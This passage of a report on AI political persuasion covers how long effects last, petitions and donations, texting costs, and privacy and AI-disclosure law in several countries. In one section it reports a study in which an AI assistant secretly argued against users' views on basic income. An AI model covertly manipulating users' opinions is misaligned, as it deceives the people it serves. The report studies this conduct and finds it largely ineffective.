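These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing inaccuracies, as the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. A campaign therefore can't rely on voter complaints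 to learn that its bot is making inaccurate claims.

A campaign's text bot is probably closer to the slowed-down AI than to the full-speed one, because nearly 300 words is very long for a text message and few voters would read several in a row. But even the slowed-down AI matched coached debaters, whom no campaign could afford to hire for thousands of conversations.

The study's design may have made the human persuaders less effective. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep them from using AI. Campaign volunteers can paste in prepared answers, so they could supply facts faster than the debaters did. The participants also didn't know their persuaders, and people may respond better to a friend or neighbour than to either a debater or an AI.

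### How long the effects last

A change of opinion is of little use to a campaign if it disappears before election day. In the *Levers* experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month. In Chen and colleagues' study of immigration, support for in-state tuition rose by about 13 points immediately after a conversation, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. The effect of a three-minute video of a teacher faded at much the same rate, so the decay isn't unique to AI.

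The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect is unlikely to be just politeness towards the researchers, since people had little reason to remember which position the AI had argued for.

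If the effects of a campaign's conversations faded at these rates, a 10-point effect would shrink to about 4 points after a month and 1.5 after five to ten months. Campaigns should therefore hold most persuasive conversations shortly before people vote, allowing for early voting. Repeating the conversation might restore the effect, but these studies tested only single conversations on an issue, so they don't show whether a second would work as well.

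### Petitions and donations

People who change their opinions don't necessarily act on them. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to get UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

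Two experiments with 14,779 people compared persuasive AI conversations with chats about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people who had the persuasive conversations also gave the organisation about £0.08 more from a bonus the researchers had paid them.

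The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither was statistically significant. With so few versions to compare, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8), so a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected.

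Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points. An AI that could combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who did. Hackenburg and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but Lin and colleagues found a similar split in the US election experiment. Each candidate's AI changed preferences mainly among the other candidate's supporters, and made its own candidate's supporters say they were more likely to vote.

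This is encouraging for fundraisers, who mostly write to people who already agree with them. A bot that talks to donors may do better by asking for a specific step than by arguing about policy. A bot meant to persuade undecided voters has to change their minds first, and many of the techniques that produced signatures did little to change opinions.

The strongest evidence on giving comes from the last experiment with expert persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking for about ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve.

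People who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than people who discussed a neutral topic. The canvassers raised giving by 6.6 pence, less than a third as much. More people gave something after talking with the AI, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

A campaign can't use these amounts to predict how much a bot would raise. Participants were giving away a small sum the researchers had just given them, and the canvassers may have been more used to talking than typing. The setting also matters a lot, since the donation effect was much smaller in the petition experiment, where the AI asked for a signature and the chance to donate came afterwards.

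The effect on giving did not last, either. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and another chance to donate, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. This matters less for fundraising than for persuasion, because the campaign receives the money straight away. But a campaign shouldn't assume that a donor persuaded by AI will keep giving without being asked again.

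Fundraising bots also have a cost advantage, because a campaign that was going to text its donors anyway pays extra only for the bot. Chen and colleagues paid about $0.05 to run the AI for one conversation. At that price, one extra $25 gift would pay for 500 conversations, though vendors will charge more. But the bot could reduce giving by keeping people talking when they would otherwise have tapped a donation link. A campaign can test this by randomly choosing half of the donors who reply and sending them straight to the donation page.

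### A biased assistant in everyday use

All these experiments began with a conversation about the chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied AI persuasion that can happen only when the topic comes up. They built a general assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for another eight weeks.

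Some participants used an AI that secretly argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations (0.49 points). If the policy had been on a ballot, covert persuasion would have changed the result by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by an estimated 21.

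The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The researchers had expected nearly everyone with the covert version to encounter it, but only a third had done so after five weeks. They then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to everyone's assistant. Even so, 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never encountered the subject.

The rarity of the covert arguments explains only part of the gap, because even among people who received them, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The assistant typically spent 54 words on basic income in such a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants also answered the survey immediately after the open conversation, whereas the covert arguments had often had days or weeks to fade. When the subject had come up within a day of the survey, the covert version's estimated effect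 was 0.099, still less than a third of the open conversation's 0.36.

People also noticed the bias. Users of the covert version were more likely to say the assistant was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it. An AI company that tried covert persuasion on a large scale could lose customers.

The experiment is good evidence about the danger of a company secretly biasing a general assistant, but a campaign's text bot introduces the subject itself, and voters who reply have chosen to talk about it. Its conversations are more like the experiment's open conversation, which worked. The difficulty is getting people to reply, and in the Wisconsin programme more than 99% didn't.

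How voters see the bot may also matter. Chen and colleagues randomly had their AI introduce itself as a human or as an AI, which made no detectable difference to its persuasiveness. Appearing partisan may do more harm. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. A candidate's bot can't hide which side it is on, but the AIs in the election experiments also had an obvious side and still changed some minds.

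### What a persuaded voter costs

The best-known cost estimate favours AI. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to talk with a chatbot, and compared the cost with that of a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip:

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
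| Chatbot, Meta ad without payment | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version of the study gives a range of $48 to $75 for chatbots.

The comparison depends almost entirely on the assumed effects. In the experiment, the chatbot and the human video both had a lasting effect of about 5 points. The researchers assumed that the chatbot would work just as well in ordinary life, while an ad would keep only 1% of its effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they had asked. At the median estimate of 14%, the cost of the ad would fall to about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, the unpaid Meta method would cost about $526.

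The researchers chose the lowest answer partly because campaigns usually have tiny effects in field experiments. Hewitt and colleagues assumed that ads cost $200 per net vote, which implies an even smaller effect. The assumption that the chatbot would be just as persuasive outside the survey is more doubtful. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their paid participants seemed more willing to engage with the chatbot than the people who came through Meta.

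They also concluded that ads are easier to scale. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and win an estimated 21,000 votes. The survey panel had only about 110,000 active US users, enough for 5,500 votes. The Meta ad offering $1 could in theory win 57,000 votes, but only if the campaign showed it to 130 million people. Of the 8,253 people who saw that ad, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, about the same as the reply rate in Wisconsin.

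Texting has similar economics. Suppose a campaign pays $3.94 per conversation, which is what it would cost if each text cost about 3.6 cents and one person in 110 replied. If the conversations raise the candidate's support by 2 points, every 100 of them gain two votes, at a cost of $197 each. The 2-point effect is a guess, though it is close to the change in voting intentions that Harris's AI produced. The table changes one assumption at a time:

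| Assumption changed | Cost per conversation | Votes per 100 conversations | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.94 | 2.0 | $197 |
| The effect is 5 points | $3.94 | 5.0 | $79 |
| The effect is 1 point | $3.94 | 1.0 | $394 |
| Only 40% of the effect lasts until election day | $3.94 | 0.8 | $493 |
| Only 70% of the people persuaded vote | $3.94 | 1.4 | $281 |
| Each text costs 5 cents | $5.50 | 2.0 | $275 |
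| Half as many people reply | $7.88 | 2.0 | $394 |

Several of these assumptions could be wrong at once. With 5-cent texts, a 1-point effect and 40% of that effect lasting, each vote would cost $1,375. But if every vote gained was a switch from the opponent, the original $197 would buy two net votes, at about $99 each.

Under the original assumptions, AI texting costs about $100 to $200 per net vote, compared with $200 for ads. Reminding supporters to vote cost only $25 per net vote in the earlier example of ordinary texts. A campaign with a limited budget should probably text its supporters first and use persuasive bots only if it has money left over.

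Even a campaign with plenty of money would soon run out of people to talk to. With a 2-point effect, a programme the size of Wisconsin's would gain only 200 votes. To gain more, the campaign would have to text the same people again, most of whom ignored the first text.

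## Privacy law on donor and voter data

Campaigns score donors and send texts using records about people, most of whom never gave the campaign their details. In the United States, a campaign can usually buy, combine and score these records legally, although federal law protects published lists of donors and restricts calls that use artificial voices. European Union law bars much of this, especially online. British parties have special permission to process data on people's political opinions but need consent to email or text them. Canada's federal parties face few rules beyond their own privacy policies.

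### Obtaining data

US states decide who can obtain their voter files and how they can be used. Anyone can download Ohio's for free. Virginia sells its list only to certain buyers, including candidates, parties and PACs. California allows political uses, including asking for donations to a candidate, but bans commercial ones. A campaign that buys a national file from a vendor has to follow the rules of each state in the file.

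Donor records have stronger protection than voter records. Committees' public FEC reports list the address, occupation and employer of donors above the $200 threshold, but 52 U.S.C. 30111(a)(4) bans using information about individual donors from those reports to solicit donations or for commercial purposes. The FEC's *Sale or use of contributor information* (2018) explains that the ban also covers charity appeals, and that a company can't use the reports even to check names on a list it already has. The ban doesn't cover academic research, so Bonica could match federal donations to a voter file.

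The FEC has applied the ban to predictive models. RevUp Software sold a tool that ranked a client's own contacts on a 100-point scale by how likely they were to give. It used about 100 pieces of data on each person as well as their federal giving history. RevUp argued that it took no names or addresses from the reports. But the FEC (2019) found reason to believe that the company had broken the law, because its software matched clients' contacts to named donors and used the results to help clients raise money. (A "reason to believe" finding is an early step in enforcement, not a final ruling.)

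Averaging the records over groups of people doesn't necessarily avoid the ban. In advisory opinion *AO 2021-05* (2021), the FEC rejected a plan by the company Tally Up to score groups of voters by their combined giving. Campaigns would have received names along with the scores, so they might have solicited some people because of their past donations. In *AO 2021-02* (2021), however, the FEC allowed a committee to use aggregated figures from its own reports in its communications, as long as nobody used them to solicit.

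To catch people who copy donors' names from a report, committees can "salt" it with up to ten fictitious donors at real addresses. If a report contained ten fictitious names and a list broker copied a random quarter of all the names in it, there would be about a 94% chance that the broker copied at least one fictitious name. An appeal sent to that name would expose the copying. The penalties can be small, however. In 1993 a court ordered the defendants in one case to pay $18,000 for knowing and wilful violations, according to the FEC. Their company had turned donor reports into a mailing list, which a broker rented to about five customers.

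Under the federal ban, campaigns can still use other sources, including their own donor files, lists rented from other committees, and consumer data. The ban doesn't cover donor records published by states and cities, which have their own rules.

About twenty states have general privacy laws, which typically let people see and delete the data a company holds about them and opt out of its sale. Most of these laws do little to restrict campaigns directly. California's applies to for-profit businesses, and Virginia's and Texas's exempt political organisations. Colorado's has no general exemption for non-profits. However, it applies to organisations that "conduct business" in the state or sell to its residents, and it is unclear whether a campaign does either. These laws also generally exclude public records such as voter files.

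Privacy laws usually cover data brokers and so can reduce the data available for campaigns to buy. Since August 2026, California has required registered brokers to process deletion requests that residents make through a single state website. A resident's request might remove a broker's estimates of her income and hobbies, but campaigns could still get her voter registration and records of any donations she has made.

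The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires campaigns to have a legal basis for obtaining personal data. A campaign that gets the data from a third party normally has to notify the people concerned within a month. If a party bought consumer data on a million people, it would have to notify all of them unless it qualified for an exception.

### The Cambridge Analytica case

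The best-known misuse of voter data involved information people had given Facebook. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher, ran a personality quiz through a Facebook app for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data on users' friends, so the app obtained information on up to 87 million people, including pages they had liked. Cambridge Analytica used the data to predict people's personalities in order to tailor political messages to them.

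In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for misleading users about their control over their data. The commission also found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived users of a quiz app by telling them that the app would not collect their names or other identifying information. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum the law then allowed.

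The regulators did not establish that the data changed any votes. The ICO reported at the end of its investigation in 2020 that the company had mostly used widely available methods, and that the company's own staff had doubted some of its claims. It found no evidence that anyone had used Kogan's data in the Brexit referendum. Later experiments on matching ads to personality have found small effects at most, so a large effect on votes is unlikely. But people lost control of the data the company took from them, whether or not the targeting worked.

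### Inferring political views

US privacy laws generally don't treat political opinions as sensitive data, so a vendor can usually estimate how likely a voter is to support a candidate or cause without asking the voter's permission. State laws more often protect data on religion, ethnic origin and health, and some require companies to get consent before using that data.

The GDPR treats political opinions as "special category" data, which organisations may not process unless a specific exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another lets a non-profit body with a political aim keep data on its members, former members and regular contacts, but not pass the data to others without consent. A party can therefore keep a record of its members, but it would struggle to justify a support score for every adult in the country.

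Estimates can count as political data even when they are wrong. Austria's postal company used social and demographic information to estimate residents' party leanings for targeted mailings. One man sued because he was offended by the party the company had linked him with. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR only if it harmed them, but that the harm doesn't have to be serious.

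UK law is more permissive towards parties. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets registered parties process data on political opinions without explicit consent when they need it for campaigning, fundraising, surveys or casework. They may not process it if doing so is likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and they must stop if a person objects in writing. The permission doesn't cover other special categories of data, such as ethnic origin and religion. In 2021 the Information Commissioner told MPs that the Conservative Party had acted illegally in buying name-based estimates of the ethnic origin and religion of about 10 million voters. The party had deleted the data by then.

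### Targeting online ads in the EU

The EU added stricter rules for online political advertising, which the European Commission says have applied in full since 10 October 2025. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), anyone who uses personal data to target political ads online must meet three conditions:

- They collected the data directly from the person.
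- The person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The targeting does not involve profiling based on special categories of data, such as political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

Consent can't override the third condition. Under the regulation's introductory text, the ban covers any category that reveals a person's political beliefs, whatever its label. An advertiser couldn't avoid it by using a model that sorts people into "green lifestyle" and "traditional values" instead of by party support. The regulation also bans targeting people known to be at least a year below voting age. Privacy regulators can impose the GDPR's highest fines, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

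The same conditions apply to ad delivery, the automated choice of which users see an ad. This is a problem for platforms because they use personal data to predict who will respond, even if the advertiser hasn't requested a particular audience. Platforms must also offer users who refuse consent an equivalent service without political advertising. If 20% of a town's 50,000 users consented, a candidate for mayor could reach at most 10,000 of them with such ads.

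Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU. It objected to the law's broad definition of political advertising, which covers attempts to influence legislation as well as elections, and to the lack of reliable data on local elections. Meta stopped carrying them on 6 October 2025. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta said the alternative was to offer a product that "doesn't work for advertisers or users" and that regulators might still find unlawful.

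The regulation did not ban political ads, so both companies could have tried to sell ads that used no personal data. They apparently decided that the revenue didn't justify the cost and legal risk. The law was indeed partly unclear. In March 2026, five months after the rules took effect, the board of EU data protection regulators was still gathering evidence for its guidelines on targeting (EDPB, 2026). Among other things, it asked how companies distinguish permitted personalisation from banned profiling.

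### After the platforms withdrew

The most detailed evidence on what happened after the withdrawal comes from Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026. Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) reports that politicians, agencies and groups linked to the ruling party, Fidesz, spent €9.2 million on Google and Meta ads in the first nine months of 2025, 87% of all political ad spending on the two platforms in Hungary. Most of the ads disappeared after the withdrawal.

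Some advertisers evaded the bans by relaunching ads as soon as Meta removed them, or by disguising political messages as cartoons. One Facebook page with only a few hundred followers ran 380 ads containing AI-generated videos about the threat of war, some of which received hundreds of thousands of views. Arning's *To Ban or not to Ban* similarly concludes that paid political ads continued but became harder to find. When a platform misclassifies a political ad as an ordinary one, researchers also lose much of the sponsor and spending information that the platform would once have published.

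Fidesz also tried to replace paid reach with unpaid posts by organising about 60,000 supporters in a private Facebook group to like and share its content. Political Capital found that this had only a modest effect. Journalists uncovered about 2,000 fake pages and profiles that promoted posts by Fidesz politicians.

Fidesz lost the election, and Hungarian fact-checkers cited by UTS (2026) argued that the withdrawal did more good than harm because it disrupted the party's propaganda. The election result is weak evidence for this, because opposition leader Péter Magyar's party had led the polls since late 2024, almost a year before the ads stopped. Magyar had also never bought political ads and already had the largest unpaid reach on Facebook, according to the German broadcaster DW.

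Less famous candidates might suffer more from the loss of ads. Who Targets Me's *Meta and Google's Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe* notes that platforms can show an unpaid post to anyone, so a local candidate in Paris may reach voters in Perpignan. Charities that campaign on political issues also lost a way to find supporters. But researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, suggest that the withdrawal could reduce well-funded parties' advantage if platforms enforce it properly. One election can't show which effect is larger, especially one in which a governing party had dominated ad spending.

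### Sharing and renting lists

A US committee may sell, rent, trade or give away its own donor list, but nobody else may copy the names from its FEC reports, even with the committee's permission. A campaign that wants another candidate's donor list therefore has to get it from that candidate. If it pays less than the normal price, the discount generally counts as a donation, subject to the legal limits.

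Donors have little control over this trade. No general federal privacy law stops a committee from renting out its donors' names, and Mathur and colleagues found that some senders shared email addresses even when their privacy policies said they wouldn't.

Voter lists can also spread beyond their original users. In April 2026, Elections Alberta obtained a court order to take down a searchable online database of 2.9 million Albertans. The Centurion Project, a separatist group, had published it using data that a political party had obtained legally, according to Scoop's *Alberta's Massive Voter Data Breach Is Just The Beginning* (2026), a press release calling for stronger privacy laws. Alberta's private-sector privacy law excludes political parties, so the province's privacy commissioner warned that she might not have the power to investigate.

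### Whether privacy law binds Canada's federal parties

Canada's two main federal privacy laws do not apply to federal political parties. In 2019, three residents of British Columbia tried to use their province's law instead, asking three parties what data they held and how they used it. The residents were not satisfied with the answers and complained to the provincial privacy commissioner. The parties argued that the provincial law did not bind them, but the commissioner ruled in 2022 that it did, and the province's Supreme Court agreed in 2024.

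The parties appealed, and Parliament then passed Bill C-4, a mostly cost-of-living bill that also exempted federal parties from provincial privacy laws, retroactive to May 2000. The Senate of Canada's *Privacy Issues Regarding Federal Political Parties under the Canada Elections Act* (2026) recounts how senators voted to make the exemption expire after three years. The House of Commons rejected that change, and the bill became law on 12 March 2026. A few weeks earlier, the appeal was still before the courts, according to the CCLA, a civil liberties group.

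Lawyers for the parties told senators that volunteers could not realistically comply with as many as 14 overlapping laws, and that voters should have the same rights wherever they live. But the federal rules aren't uniform, because each party writes its own privacy policy. The official who enforces them said her office would have to become expert in 15 policies, many of them vague and often revised. A single national law with real minimum standards would meet the parties' objection and still protect voters.

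Parliament soon revised the rules again with Bill C-25, which became law in June 2026 (Riehl, *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures*, 2026). The version introduced in March required parties' policies to include security safeguards, a ban on selling personal information, and a promise to notify people of breaches that could seriously harm them. In *Still Not a Privacy Law* (2026), Geist noted that this version gave people no right to see or correct their data, did not require consent, and set no limit on how long parties could keep it. The Canadian Bar Association objected that voters might learn what data a party held on them only after someone had stolen it.

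Because of these gaps, Canadians have no right under federal law to find out whether a party's predictive model has wrongly scored them as likely donors or as opponents.

### Calling and texting

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, the main US federal law on automated calls, requires a campaign to get a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The ruling covers conversational bots like Ashley as well as recorded messages. People can sue for $500 per illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate, so 10,000 AI calls made without consent could cost a campaign at least $5 million.

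The rules for home landlines are looser. A campaign can make up to three artificial-voice calls to a line in 30 days without consent if it identifies itself and offers a way to opt out. The national Do Not Call Registry doesn't cover political calls, so a volunteer can phone people on it.

Federal law requires a campaign to get consent for texts only if it uses an "autodialer". In 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Software that texts a list of voters usually falls outside the definition, whether a volunteer or a language model writes the messages. A campaign can therefore legally have a bot text someone without the consent it would need to have the bot call them. This difference comes from a law written long before text bots, and has little to do with whether texts or calls are more persuasive or intrusive.

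In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that federal trial judges don't have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law. A judge could therefore decide that an AI voice isn't artificial, though the ordinary meaning of the word makes this unlikely. Since April 2025, the FCC has also required callers to honour, within ten business days, any reasonable request to stop calls or texts that need consent. Phone companies require political groups to register before sending mass texts from ordinary numbers, and industry guidelines call for recipients' consent even where federal law doesn't.

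UK law treats political messages as direct marketing, so parties need consent to email or text individuals or make automated calls to them. The ICO fined the Conservative Party £10,000 in 2021 for emailing 51 people without their consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised the maximum fine for unlawful messages from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. It also lets charities, but not parties, email existing supporters without separate consent if they offer an opt-out.

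EU countries generally require consent for marketing emails and texts, but they differ on how far this requirement covers political messages. Canada's anti-spam law exempts messages from parties and candidates whose main purpose is to ask for donations, so federal parties can send fundraising texts without the consent a shop would need to send marketing texts.

### One email list in Virginia and in France

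Suppose a campaign with 50,000 email subscribers wants to buy data on their incomes and interests, score how likely each person is to give, and send different appeals to people with high and low scores.

| Step | Virginia | France |
|---|---|---|
| Buy consumer data and match it to the list | Lawful | Very hard to justify, and unusable for targeting online appeals |
| Score people for likely giving | Lawful without federal donor reports | Unlawful for online targeting if the score uses or reveals political opinions |
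| Email only the people with high scores | Lawful | Unlawful with these scores |
| Email everyone the same appeal | Lawful | Lawful if they subscribed and agreed to such emails |

Virginia's privacy law exempts the campaign but not the broker. The broker must remove people who have opted out of the sale of their data, and get consent to process data that reveals a person's religion or ethnic origin. The campaign should ask the vendor in writing whether the model uses federal giving histories, because the ban on using them applies in every state. The federal spam law covers commercial email, so it doesn't require the campaign to have consent for its appeals.

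In France, the purchased data don't meet the EU regulation's first condition, because the campaign didn't collect them from the subscribers. Asking the subscribers for consent afterwards would not solve this. Even a score based only on the campaign's own records may be illegal for this purpose, because past gifts to a party and a high score for giving to it again are both strong evidence of political opinions. The regulation's exception for newsletters to members and subscribers doesn't apply if the sender uses personal data to select who gets which message.

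The French campaign could instead ask subscribers which topics they want to hear about and get their explicit consent to use the answers, as long as the answers don't reveal their political opinions. It could probably still run an A/B test, since a random split doesn't depend on anyone's characteristics. The European Union's targeting conditions apply only to online advertising, so a party could also use its own donor records to decide which regular supporters to send a letter, though the GDPR would still apply.

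The French campaign loses more by having to ask a retired teacher and a company director for the same amount than by sending an appeal to everyone, since extra emails cost almost nothing.

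## Disclosure rules and AI companies' limits on campaign use

When a campaign contacts someone, the law may require it to disclose who paid for the message, that AI made the content, or that the recipient is talking with a machine. In the United States, fundraising emails from federal campaigns must almost always name the sponsor. Rules about AI content mostly cover realistic images, audio and video of people, so an email written by a language model generally needs no label. Only some states require text bots to identify themselves.

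| Message | Name the sponsor? | Disclose AI content? | Disclose a machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraising email from a federal committee | Yes, above 500 similar emails | Generally no, if it is only text | Doesn't apply |
| Conversation with a text bot | In some states | Generally no, if it is only text | In some states |
| Paid ad with a realistic AI imitation of a candidate | Yes | In most states, with exceptions | Doesn't apply |

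### Who paid for the message

A political committee that sends more than 500 substantially similar emails must include a notice such as "Paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee", according to the FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers*. Committees also need notices on their public websites, on paid ads, and in phone banks that make more than 500 similar calls within 30 days. A group working independently of a candidate must add that no candidate authorised the message.

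AI could complicate the 500-email threshold. For mailings and calls, the FEC treats messages built from one template as similar even if the name, job or location varies. If a committee used a language model to write each of 100,000 emails from scratch, it could argue that no 500 of them were similar. But it would have little reason to make that argument, because the notice costs nothing and donors expect to see it.

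Text messages aren't on the FEC's list. In 2002, when a text could hold only 160 characters, the commission advised a company that political ads sent by text didn't need the notice. Some states have since required it for texts. Florida requires political texts to name the sponsor or link to a page that does (*Fla. Stat. 106.147*). Only the first text in a same-day exchange needs the notice, so a bot could give it once and keep texting a voter that day without repeating it.

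In August 2022, anonymous texts told Kansas voters that voting yes on a ballot amendment would protect women's choice on abortion, when it would have done the opposite. Two months later, Iowa's ethics board decided to require sponsor notices on some political texts, as Barton (2022) reported in *Iowa ethics board will require attribution for political texts*.

In the summer of 2026 the FEC lacked a quorum, so it could not vote to penalise a federal committee that left out a required notice.

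### Federal decisions on AI content

In July 2023, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to clarify that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) says the group cited a deepfake in which Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, appeared indifferent to police killings. After receiving more than 2,000 comments, the FEC voted in September 2024 not to write a new rule. It issued guidance that the ban applies whatever technology someone uses, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024).

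The ban applies only to candidates or their agents who pose as another candidate or party in a damaging way, and to anyone who falsely claims to represent a candidate or party when asking for donations. A scammer whose bot poses as Donald Trump to raise money therefore breaks the law. Trump's own campaign can have a bot write in his voice, even if an elderly donor believes Trump is writing the texts. A super PAC that isn't acting as a candidate's agent can also fabricate an opponent's words without breaking this law, unless it uses the fake to ask for money in someone else's name.

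In July 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed requiring broadcasters and cable and satellite operators to ask political advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated content, and to tell the audience if it did. The proposal didn't cover online ads, emails or texts. The FCC never adopted it, and Brendan Carr, who had voted against it, became chairman in January 2025.

### What state laws cover

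More than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political ads by June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). The most common kind requires a label on deepfakes. Others, such as those in Maryland and Texas, ban realistic impersonations intended to deceive voters. In Montana and Virginia, a candidate can sue over an unauthorised AI imitation much as a company would sue over a copied trademark. Greenwood's October count of 30 included only states that require some form of disclaimer.

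AI disclosure laws rarely affect fundraising emails or text bots. Florida, for example, requires an AI label when an ad appears to show a real person doing something that didn't happen and the sponsor meant to harm a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. A text bot that argues for a candidate would need a label only if it sent the voter a deceptive image or recording.

Many of the laws also apply only close to an election. Texas bans political deepfakes in the last 30 days before an election and makes violations a misdemeanour. PolitiFact reported that the group Citizens for Sanity posted six ads with AI-generated content mocking James Talarico, the state's Democratic Senate candidate, almost six months before the 2026 election. Even when an ad has a label, viewers may miss it. The Express Tribune (2026) described a realistic deepfake about a candidate's old social media posts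 that was labelled "AI-generated" in small type in the lower right-hand corner.

Laws that require a bot to identify itself are a separate and much smaller group. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot online to influence a vote if the operator intends to mislead people about whether it is a machine. The law defines "online" as appearing on public websites and apps, so it's unclear whether it covers ordinary text messages, and an operator who didn't intend to mislead anyone may not be breaking it. The EU's AI Act has a broader rule that requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A separate EU regulation on political advertising requires ads to name their sponsor.

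### Free-speech challenges

California passed two of the most ambitious deepfake laws in 2024. One let people sue over materially deceptive AI content about an election and allowed satire only if it had a label. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris ad using an AI imitation of her voice, challenged both laws in federal court. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in October 2024 and struck down both in August 2025. He ruled that the first violated the First Amendment and that the second conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post. A court has also overturned Hawaii's deepfake law. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes the California and Hawaii rulings to the laws' inadequate protection for satire.

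Minnesota's law is harsher than a labelling rule because it makes sharing some deepfakes a crime, even if they are labelled. Kohls challenged that law too, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator. In January 2025, a federal judge declined to block it, without finding it constitutional. She reasoned that Kohls's videos were obvious parodies that the law probably didn't cover, and that Franson had waited too long to ask for an emergency order. The social media company X filed its own challenge that April. Wiley Rein's June 2026 survey did not list Minnesota among the states whose laws courts had overturned.

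Opponents of these laws argue that the First Amendment protects political speech even when it is false, so a state must show that it restricts no more speech than necessary. A candidate can answer a fake video publicly or sue for defamation under existing law. A required label can also spoil a joke. California's law required text so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

States reply that a convincing fake released two days before an election leaves no time to respond, and that a defamation suit may take years. They also argue that a label adds information without stopping anyone from speaking. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but voted eight to one to uphold rules requiring ads to identify their sponsors.

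The comparison with sponsor notices is weaker if an AI label makes people distrust an ad. Adam Silver, chair of the state commission that enforces California's campaign rules, raised this problem in Greenwood's *Q&A* (2026). Research by the American Association of Political Consultants had found that a disclaimer changes how some voters interpret an ad, and Silver said the label was becoming "an intermediary" between the campaign and the voter. His commission enforces a separate California law, not part of Kohls's case, that requires political committees to label certain AI-generated ads. A law like this, limited to paid ads by committees, will probably be easier to defend in court than a ban on what anyone can post.

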